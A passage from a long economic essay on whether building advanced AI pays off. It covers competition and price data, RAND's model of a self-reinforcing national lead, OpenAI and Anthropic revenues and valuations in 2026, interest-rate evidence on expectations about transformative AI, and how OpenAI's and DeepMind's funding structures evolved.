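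His price comparisons are correct. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, or 34 times as much. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies widely. Gemini 4 Argon generated more than twice as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra.

He also reports that six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese and open. At those prices, V4 Pro would have to generate 34 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 to earn the same income from them, so a ranking by use is a poor guide to which companies earn the most.

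Some of his other figures are less reliable. He cites forecasts by Karger and colleagues to show that experts expect modest growth. He correctly says that growing tenfold in ten years means growing 26% a year, but he calls the difference between that and the forecast of 2.5% "two orders of magnitude", when 26% is only about ten times 2.5%. He also writes that none of the forecasts for rapid AI progress even doubles the normal rate of growth, but he gives that rate as 1.7%, and the forecasts of 3.5%, 4.0% and 5.3% are all more than double that.

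His main historical example is Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet. Its shares fell by 86% to 88% after March 2000 and took until December 2025 to recover, although its revenue kept growing. His figures, a peak value of $555 billion and a loss of $431 billion, imply a fall of 78%. Cisco's shareholders lost money because they had paid too much for a profitable company. The example is a good warning about share prices, but it doesn't show how much of the internet's value Cisco kept.

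Even if competition is as fierce as Graylin expects, AI developers could still earn a lot. If AI did all the world's white-collar work and developers kept 2% of the $30 trillion wage bill, they would earn $600 billion a year between them. Graylin puts American spending on AI equipment in 2026 at more than $800 billion. Whether that spending would pay off depends on how soon the $600 billion would arrive and how many companies would share it. He makes a strong case that the first laboratory won't collect the wage bill, but he hasn't shown that building superintelligence would lose money.

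### RAND's case for a lasting lead

Graylin's evidence comes from a period when leads have been short. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, the RAND economist who compared Tool World with Agent World, asks what would have to be true for an early lead to keep growing. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens by itself until the follower can't catch up in any useful time, whatever policy it tries. The term refers only to economic strength, not to whether the leader would use it to dominate anyone.

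His model has two groups of countries, a leader and a follower. Better AI leads people to use more of it. Using it produces experience and data that improve the AI. The extra income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow still more use. Three gaps between the leader and the follower change over time:

**yearly change in quality gap = b × gap in actual use − l × quality gap**

**yearly change in use gap = c × quality gap − g × use gap − a penalty if use outruns hardware**

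**yearly change in hardware gap = m × income gap − k × hardware gap**

The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means equality and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. b measures how much use improves the AI, c measures how much a better AI increases use, and m measures how strongly extra income increases hardware. l, g and k are the rates at which the follower catches up in quality, use and hardware. If l is 0.14, the quality gap halves in about five years if nothing else adds to it.

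Sytsma also allows l to be negative, in which case better AI helps to build still better AI and the lead in quality reinforces itself. This is an intelligence explosion for the leader alone. The leader also has a head start in all three areas that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.

When hardware is plentiful, the lead fades if l × g is greater than b × c. Suppose the follower closes 20% of the gap in quality and 20% of the gap in use each year, so that l × g is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the follower is copying quickly. Sytsma calls this second case a development flywheel. If l is negative, the lead always grows.

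When hardware is scarce, each side can use only as much AI as its chips can run. If investment responds quickly, the lead then fades when l × (k − m) is greater than b × m. The chip shortage slows the leader at first, but a leader that spends much of its extra income on chips can make the shortage permanent for the follower, which has less money to spend. With l and k at 0.2, m at 0.1 and b at 0.9, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, so the lead grows.

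A developer could therefore gain lasting dominance in two ways. Its AI could speed up its own improvement, or the developer could accumulate more money, hardware and experience than its rivals without any such speed-up. A lead fades when rivals copy quickly and can buy hardware, when using an AI teaches its makers little, and when the leader spends its extra income on something other than extending its lead.

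#### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He counted how many reached a hundredfold gap in income within twenty years, for which the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment responds | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than a hundredfold | Lead reaches a hundredfold |
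|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes the final gap larger but has almost no effect on whether the lead fades. In the middle group, the leaders were on average only about 30% richer than the followers after twenty years.

Of all the simulations, 2,024 (51%) reached the hundredfold gap. In 1,942 of those (96%), the AI was speeding up its own improvement. Reinvestment in hardware produced 80, and the development flywheel only 2, because a leader whose use of AI grows quickly soon runs short of chips. The leads driven by self-improvement took about ten years to reach a hundredfold. In the plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years for the others.

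The 51% depends heavily on the ranges he chose. He drew l evenly from between −0.50 and 0.30, so by assumption the lead reinforced itself in about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If self-reinforcement were given a 10% chance instead, and the rest of the model stayed the same, the chance of a hundredfold gap would be about 13%.

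The lower limit of −0.50 comes from estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress. It also relies on guesses that half of software progress matters for quality in general and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after rivals had copied what they could.

His ranges for b and c also favour the leader. He drew both evenly from 0 to 1 because he had no evidence to go on, so their product averages 0.25, while l × g is at most 0.108 in his ranges. So when hardware is plentiful, the lead grows in most combinations even if the AI can't improve itself. Many of those leads would fade if experience with customers added only a little to the next model.

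Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy limited the leader's research, hardware and ability to learn from use. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement but in only 12% of those with it. A milder policy, which kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented that gap in 19% of cases without self-improvement and 1% with it. A weak policy adopted early generally worked better than a strong one adopted late.

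The model leaves out trade in goods between the two sides, so the follower can't get richer by buying the leader's cheap products. It assumes perfectly competitive markets, although Sytsma notes that AI might well produce a few dominant companies. Like Agent World, it also assumes that AI is safe and can replace any worker.

### From countries to companies

Parts of the loop also apply to companies. A developer with better models attracts more customers, learns from them, earns more and can buy more chips. If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the best AI benefits first.

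Countries and developers fund their investment differently, though. A country gets richer whether the gains go to its developers, to the companies that use AI or to consumers, and it can tax and invest all of them. A developer can reinvest only its own profit and what investors will lend or give it. If AI adds $1 trillion to a country's income and the developer keeps 2% of that, it has $20 billion to spend on chips. Investors may provide much more in the hope of future profits, but they can do the same for its rivals. A rival may also have money from another business, as Google does from advertising, in which case falling behind in AI would not leave it short of funds, unlike Sytsma's follower.

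Copying is probably also quicker between companies than between countries. An engineer who leaves one Californian developer can join another nearby, and both can rent the same kinds of chips. A government may stop a company from buying its competitors or break it up, but can't easily do either to a foreign country. The developers also own parts of each other. Graylin reports that stakes in private AI companies produced nearly 60% of the income of Amazon and Alphabet, Google's owner, in the first quarter of 2026. An owner who profits from a rival's success has less reason to try to drive it out of business.

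But a company can grow much faster than a country, because it starts small and can hire from everywhere. It can also refuse to sell, as the imaginary UberTool did, whereas Sytsma's leader grows rich by using AI throughout its economy.

Graylin and Sytsma could therefore both be right. The United States or China might gain a lasting economic lead from AI while the company that built the first AGI earned ordinary profits. But Graylin also disputes that a country's lead would last. He points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and that China has narrowed the gap in AI despite chip export controls. According to Sytsma's summary, however, DeepSeek closed a gap in ability but not the gaps in use and hardware.

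### What evidence would decide between them

The most important unknown is whether l is positive or negative. If having a lead helps a developer extend it, rivals should take longer to match the best model with each generation. Google's recovery in September 2026 suggests that this time has not started to lengthen. But rankings include only models that outsiders can test, and developers have stronger ones in private. A better measure would compare the capabilities of each developer's unreleased models on the same date, but only the developers, or auditors with access to all the models, could make that comparison.

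Prices are easier to observe. If the first builder has a lasting hold on its customers, they will keep paying a premium after a rival offers equal quality for less. If Graylin is right, that premium will disappear within months. In November 2026, Neon matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the coding index at less than half the cost. If Anthropic still sells as much coding work at the old price by the middle of 2027, either customers find it hard to leave or the index doesn't measure something they care about.

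Someone could also estimate b, the benefit of experience, by checking whether the developers with the most users improve fastest. Google already had an enormous number of users when it fell to tenth place, which is evidence against a large b. But one slow year could have other causes, and developers may learn the most from difficult professional work, which Google may have had less of.

The hardware route would also be visible, because one company's share of the world's AI chips would grow year after year, paid for out of its profits from AI. If several companies keep buying chips with money from investors or older businesses, the leader isn't yet shutting anyone out. Open-weight models limit how long the first builder can expect to charge for an ability before anyone with enough hardware can offer it too. That limit is the number of months these models trail the leader on work that customers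 pay for.

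## What do revenues and market prices say about the payoff so far?

Nobody has earned anything from superintelligence yet, but developers already sell weaker AI systems. Revenues show what today's models bring in, while share prices and interest rates give some idea of what people expect from future ones.

### What customers pay

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. Annualised revenue is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so $4.2 billion in one month becomes about $50 billion. OpenAI would not explain its method to Forlini. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes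 the calculation as income from active subscriptions plus projected customer usage, based on recent use.

The figure is at least consistent with OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for July to September, almost 50% more than in the previous three months. Four such quarters make only $40 billion, but sales rose during the quarter. If they grew smoothly at that pace, the yearly rate at the end of September was about $49 billion. Because of this rise during the third quarter, OpenAI could take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth, 25% more than in the third, without growing at all after September.

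Revenue reportedly stalled because GPT-6.2 was poorly received and customers did not increase their spending. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, so a model can do well on a general index and still disappoint paying customers.

In September, news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does. The lower figure in October reflects a different accounting method, not a loss of business. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the cut is $20 and the developer's other costs are $60, the profit is $20 under either method, but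 Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and a profit margin of 20%, while OpenAI's gives $80 and 25%.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Dina. OpenAI's appeared to be 41% lower. It would have been about $14 billion, or 17% lower than Anthropic's, if counting partner sales in full raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue by the same proportion as its annualised figure.

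Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes Anthropic's results from the prospectus for its initial public offering. Third-quarter revenue was twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so about a tenth of the growth Anthropic would otherwise have had that quarter went to its customers. This is a fairly direct measure of the competition described in the previous section, though it covers only three months.

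### What the developers and cloud companies spend

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Including that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss that Landymore reports. But the adjusted loss per dollar of sales fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

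Anthropic is much closer to breaking even, and its result depends even more on the definition:

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result with all costs | Loss of $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |

Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that came from its convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss.

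Both kinds of loss differ from cash spent. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. Anthropic expects long-term contracts to be cheaper than the short-term computing that pushed it into a loss, but it has to pay for them even if a rival takes its customers.

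The cloud companies that own much of this hardware spend more than the developers do. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers.

| | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
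|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late, not because it wanted less.

If $730 billion of equipment lasts five years and its owners want a return of 10% a year, it has to bring in about $193 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $118 billion a year at their latest rates, so even their entire revenue couldn't repay a single year's spending on those terms. The four companies also earn money by using part of the equipment for search, advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud customers, and the buildings will last longer than five years. Still, each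 further year of spending at this level adds another $193 billion to what the equipment must earn annually, and the companies are evidently counting on much larger sales than AI brings in now.

### Working backwards from a share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company offered 980 million shares at $83 and they closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, puts the value at $1.3 trillion. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and noteholders have a right to receive later. By 4 December the price was 45% above the offer price, which makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion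 on the larger count and $1.6 trillion on the smaller.

OpenAI has no market price yet. According to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026), it was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Investors had not yet agreed to the new terms.

A share price can be turned into the sales that would justify it:

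**yearly revenue needed = value today × (1 + r)^n ÷ (m × profit margin)**

Here r is the return investors want, n is the number of years they will wait, and m is the number of years' profit a buyer will pay for the company at the end. If investors value Anthropic at $2.2 trillion and want a return of 10% a year for ten years, the company must be worth $5.7 trillion in 2036. If it is by then a mature business that sells for 20 times its yearly profit, it needs a yearly profit of $285 billion. With a profit margin of 25%, that takes revenue of $1.14 trillion a year, which is about 17 times its third-quarter rate and requires growth of about 33% a year for a decade.

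| Return wanted | Revenue needed at a 15% margin | At a 25% margin | At a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1.4 trillion | $0.87 trillion | $0.54 trillion |
| 10% | $1.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $0.71 trillion |
| 15% | $3.0 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The calculation assumes that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If it has to sell more shares to pay for computing, today's shareholders will own less of the company in 2036, so the total will have to be larger.

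Revenue of $1.14 trillion is just under 4% of the $30 trillion that Graylin gives for the world's white-collar pay, but that share understates the value AI would have to create, because developers keep only part of it. If they keep 2%, as past innovators did, Anthropic's AI alone would have to create about $14 trillion of value a year for the company to earn a profit of $285 billion. If they keep 10%, the figure falls to $2.9 trillion. Buyers at this price are therefore betting either that AI will replace a very large amount of work or that Anthropic will keep more of the value than innovators usually have.

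We can't tell which from the price, which also averages over good and bad outcomes. Investors who gave Anthropic a one-in-five chance of success, and expected nothing otherwise, would need the successful company to earn five times as much as if success were certain, about $1.4 trillion a year. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where the builder had a 20% chance of creating a $100 trillion machine in ten years. To be worth $2.2 trillion on that basis alone, the builder would have to keep about 29% of the machine's value, or only 0.2% if the machine were worth Russell's $13.5 quadrillion.

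### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

Companies selling shares to the public often state the size of the market they hope to serve. SpaceX put its market at $28.5 trillion in its filing, a figure Graylin takes to include wages.

Such a number is the total customers might spend in every business the company could enter. It is a sign of what management wants investors to have in mind, since a company planning only to sell chatbots would not have needed to count spending outside the software industry. It isn't a forecast of SpaceX's sales, because SpaceX would have to share the market with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers. SpaceX also gives no reason to think the market would stay the same size once machines did the work. In the earlier example of a family buying legal advice, spending fell by 80% as the price collapsed. A similar fall would shrink the $22.8 trillion business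 portion to less than $5 trillion, even though customers would get far more for their money.

Investors do not seem to have taken the figure literally. ABC News put SpaceX's value at about $1.95 trillion in November, down from $2.1 trillion on its first day of trading in June. Assuming a 10% return, a ten-year wait and a 25% margin, that price requires revenue of about $1 trillion a year, or 3.5% of the claimed market. Some of that revenue would have to come from rockets and satellites, so the share investors expect from AI is even smaller.

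### Cisco and the internet

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money on it. Graylin's example is Cisco, which was worth $555 billion at its peak in March 2000. To justify that value, Cisco needed to earn about $72 billion in 2010, according to the formula above with the same 10% return, ten-year wait and price of 20 times profit. It reported a profit of $7.8 billion for that financial year.

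Yet Cisco's revenue had more than doubled since 2000, from about $19 billion to $40 billion, and its profit had almost tripled. People were using the internet for shopping, telephone calls and films, much as the optimists had predicted. Much of the benefit went to those users, and much of the profit went to companies such as Google that used the network without having built it. A buyer in 2000 who knew what Cisco would earn in 2010 should have paid about $60 billion for the company. Including the cash Cisco spent buying back shares would raise that figure, but it would still be far below $555 billion.

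Cisco's market value peaked at about 29 times its yearly revenue. Anthropic's is about 32 times its yearly revenue rate in the third quarter using the larger share count, and 24 times using the smaller. But Anthropic is growing far faster. Cisco's revenue grew by just over half in its 2000 financial year, while Anthropic's recently grew by nearly that much in three months. If Anthropic kept up that pace for another year, the ratio would fall to about 7. If growth keeps slowing as it did between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's shareholders may suffer losses like those of Cisco's shareholders, whether or not somebody builds AGI.

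### The test from interest rates

Share prices don't clearly show what investors expect from transformative AI, because the technology could make a company very profitable, ruin it or kill its shareholders. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking instead at real interest rates, the return lenders earn above inflation. They argued that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should raise long-term real rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer or dead in twenty years, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

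A standard formula puts this in numbers:

**real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion × growth) + yearly chance of catastrophe**

Impatience is how strongly people prefer to consume now even if they won't be richer later. Aversion is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, an aversion of 1 and growth of 1.5% per person, the real interest rate is 2.5%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. Growth of 1.5% with a 3% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5.5%.

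Chow and colleagues compared countries and periods, and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where growth turns out faster. There is less evidence on catastrophe, but they cited earlier studies in which people who were more afraid of nuclear war saved less. The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was about 1.6% at the end of 2022, and they concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next thirty years.

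How much can a bond market really rule out? Consider a bond that pays out in thirty years. If the economy grows by 30% a year for the last twenty of them, people will be hundreds of times richer and will hardly notice the payment. If they are dead, it is worth nothing to them. A 10% chance of either outcome therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10%, and that small loss, spread over thirty years, adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly return:

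| Chance of explosive growth or extinction | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 7.9% |

So the test counts strongly against the view that transformative AI is nearly certain within a decade or two, but only weakly against the view that the chance is one in ten. Many people who worry about AI would put the chance somewhere in between.

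During 2025 the thirty-year real yield was mostly near 2.5%, almost a percentage point higher than at the end of 2022. If fear or hope about AI explained the whole rise, the rise would correspond to an extra probability of roughly 24%. But the American government was also borrowing heavily, and the Federal Reserve was reducing its bond holdings, so AI probably explains much less of it. The US Treasury publishes the yield every working day, so readers can compare the latest figure with the table.

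A more direct approach is to measure how bond yields change when AI improves. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, across ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and company bonds. In a simple version of the model above, this means that after a release investors either expected consumption to grow more slowly or thought extreme outcomes, good and bad, had become less likely.

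This is the opposite of what one would predict if each release convinced investors that AGI was closer. It doesn't show that they dismissed AI, though, because yields would also fall if a good model disappointed investors who had expected a better one. Bond yields respond to other news too, and two years contain only a limited number of major releases.

High share prices are compatible with ordinary interest rates. The $1.14 trillion of revenue that Anthropic needs is about 1% of today's world output, so an investor could pay $2.2 trillion for the company while expecting it to become the largest software business in history and the rest of the economy to grow at its usual pace. If investors think this way, they have priced in a very profitable tool and see little or no chance of superintelligence.

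### Why prices may not reveal beliefs

The interest-rate test depends on the assumption that ordinary savers will share in the growth. If they expect the owners of chips to get rich while their own jobs disappear, they should save more now, which would push rates down. The falling yields that Andrews and Farboodi report would also fit this explanation. The market could therefore look much the same whether or not people expected AGI.

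It is also hard to profit from being right. An investor in 2023 who thought rates were far too low could bet against thirty-year bonds, but might have to hold the bet for ten years before anyone else agreed, and most funds would lose their clients long before that. A correct bet on extinction never pays out usefully. Unless enough money backs the informed view, prices reflect the views of people who haven't thought much about the question. Such people can be slow to react. The S&P 500 set a record on 19 February 2020, weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then fell by a third.

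Anthropic's first day of trading shows how rough a measure a share price can be. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, half a trillion more than at the offer price a few hours earlier. By the close, about half of that gain was gone. The long-run value of AI can't have changed that much in an afternoon. The offering covered only about 5% of the company's shares, and when so few are available, a fairly small number of enthusiasts can set the price for the rest.

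Price changes are sometimes easier to interpret when several are compared. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, though its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before had also unsettled investors. Anthropic's shares hardly moved. Traders apparently concluded that OpenAI would buy less hardware, but not that customers had lost interest in the kind of AI that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

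## Which kinds of organisation does the money favour?

The best-known AI developers of 2026 include a search company, a company that a non-profit controls, and a start-up whose founders used to work at that company. In his talk "Superintelligence: The Driving Problem", Tim Tyler, who made videos about the future of intelligent machines, tried to predict who would build the first superintelligence. The talk is undated but probably from about 2009, because it mentions Deep Green, an American military computing project of the late 2000s, and Tyler was making similar videos that year, including *Ultimate Encephalization Quotient*.

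### Tyler's three clues

A driving problem is one that leads people to develop something with wider uses. For example, the effort to build an atomic bomb produced nuclear power, and the ancient Greeks developed water power to grind grain. Some inventions, such as penicillin, have no driving problem because somebody found them by accident.

Tyler used three clues to guess the driving problem for superintelligence. The first was money, because the research would be expensive. He thought people with supercomputers would have the necessary hardware about ten years before people with desktops. (If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, someone who can spend 32 times as much gets a ten-year lead.) This pointed to governments, search companies and investment managers, which all already ran enormous computers.

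His second clue was how quickly developers can build something, test it and try again, since quicker cycles help them learn faster. Robots are slow to test, and even a program that acts on the internet has to wait for the network. Go needs deep thought, but programs can play it very fast because the whole game runs inside the computer.

The third clue came from Good's idea of machines designing better machines. Tyler thought the job would be mostly done once a machine could design intelligent machines, so perhaps researchers should work on that directly. He compared the task to writing a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's instructions into code a machine can run.

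These clues conflict. A program that trades shares can earn cash, and a Go program can be sold for some money, but a better compiler is very hard to sell. The work that pays soonest therefore seemed to lead least directly to superintelligence. Tyler expected money to decide which organisation built superintelligence, and the other two clues to influence how it did the work.

He ranked search companies first, stock traders second and global conglomerates third. The National Security Agency had powerful computers and very clever staff, but he doubted that a government department would build a superintelligent agent, because he had trouble imagining the budget request for one. DARPA, the American military's research agency, didn't seem to be trying hard. He thought governments had contributed mainly by paying for academic research.

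### Paying for a machine that loses money

Tyler assumed that the builder would need income along the way. In "Billion Dollar Bots", a post from the same 2008 debate as Hanson's UberTool, the economist James Miller imagined funders who might not care about such income. Miller's bots are brain emulations, computer models detailed enough to think as a particular person does. He supposed that a group with $300 million would rent hardware instead of buying it. If the group needed only a thousand hours to prove that it had made a bot, it could rent machines worth about $3 billion.

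Miller guessed that the first bot might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Running it for a thousand hours would produce the equivalent of a hundred hours of human thought, at $3 million an hour. No employer would pay that for the work alone, but Miller expected many firms and rich individuals to accept a large loss for the prestige and a place in the history books. Everyone would know that computing was getting cheaper, and if the cost halved every two years, it would reach $30 an hour after about 33 years, soon enough for many people to expect cheap bots in their lifetimes. Miller predicted that governments would respond by spending trillions.

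Carl Shulman, who took part in the same debate, saw a difficulty with borrowing the money. A firm attempting an intelligence explosion could promise its lenders absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, it might be too powerful for any court to make it pay, so the lenders would have to rely on its honour.

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), Miller considered a company with publicly traded shares that might build AGI and thereby make money worthless. In a comment printed with the chapter, Hanson replied that private firms, whose shares don't trade on an exchange, were more likely to take on ambitious, risky AI projects. He cited figures showing that private firms made 54.5% of American business investment in 2007 and responded 3.5 times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities. He thought public firms mostly choose projects that poorly informed shareholders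 can feel confident about. In 83.2% of private firms, the manager is a controlling shareholder, who can choose projects for reasons other than their effect on the share price.

Those figures cover everything from family farms to large manufacturers, so they are only weak evidence about AI laboratories. Hanson also rejected Miller's picture of a single firm developing the whole system. *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as expecting an industry in which each firm makes a small part and competes with several others to make it. The industry of 2026 is somewhere in between, because developers depend on other companies for chips, data centres and data, but each trains its own general model.

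### Search profits and DeepMind

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, raised its first money by selling shares to private investors, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. They profited when Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The sale gave Google the researchers and the right to use their work, and gave DeepMind a rich owner and a promise that Google would set up an ethics board.

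Revenue from search advertising then paid for years of research that earned little income. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Alphabet's shareholders had no promise of a return from this project, but they had little power to object because Google's two founders held most of the votes.

DeepMind also chose Go, the game Tyler had suggested. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016. A later version played itself 4.9 million times in three days and became stronger than the one that beat Lee. A company could not have run millions of tests on a robot in that time.

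But Go was not the driving problem for the general models that companies sell today. Most descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and tested mainly on translation. Translation had customers, plenty of data and fairly quick tests. Google's search business helped pay for an important step towards general models, as Tyler expected, but OpenAI, a much smaller organisation, was the first to turn the design into a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

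### How OpenAI changed what it promised

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. Donors got no shares, just a promise that the organisation would try to develop AGI for everyone's benefit.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors. OpenAI said at the time that the first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and that any further profit would go to the non-profit. The cap was generous, since a hundredfold return over ten years is 58% a year. But OpenAI also warned investors in its investment documents to think of their money as a kind of donation, and said that it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI.

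Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the point of licensing some technology was "to fund our efforts to build AGI". OpenAI faced Tyler's conflict because it had said the same year that it could create the most value by developing new technology rather than commercial products, but it needed money from a company that wanted products.

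OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", and news reports said that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. A cap that rises by 20% a year hardly limits an investor who wants a 10% annual return, because the present value of the largest possible payment grows the longer the investor waits.

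On 28 October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. All of its owners now hold ordinary shares:

| Owner at the change | Share | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit, under a new name) | 26% | Control of the board, and more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
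| Microsoft | About 27% | Use of OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | Ordinary shares |

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and valued its stake at about $135 billion, roughly ten times as much. OpenAI's restructuring also affected how much it could raise next. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had reportedly approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

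What did the charity give up? Suppose investors had put in $60 billion with an average cap of ten times their money, and that the charity received nothing until they had collected all $600 billion. Ignoring the Foundation's right to extra shares, the two arrangements compare like this:

| OpenAI's total profit, in present value | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
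|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion (2% of a $100 trillion machine) | $1.4 trillion | $520 billion |
| $50 trillion (50% of it) | $49.4 trillion | $13 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the charity does better with shares if the profit is below about $810 billion, and worse above that. The caps would have mattered most if OpenAI had built something like superintelligence and kept much of its value, which is also when investors would most want them gone. The right to extra shares gives the charity back some of the difference, but only if the share price rises by more than about 17% a year for 15 years.

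The Foundation can still replace every director of the company, but its power has practical limits. When the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. A board cannot easily defy the employees and computing suppliers it depends on, whatever its legal rights.

Some funders wanted access to technology more than income. In 2024 several technology companies were reportedly considering investing in OpenAI, and according to Fortune (2024), some of them mainly wanted to stay close to the company and secure access to its technology. Such a funder might invest even if it expected OpenAI to make little profit.

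### From private to public money

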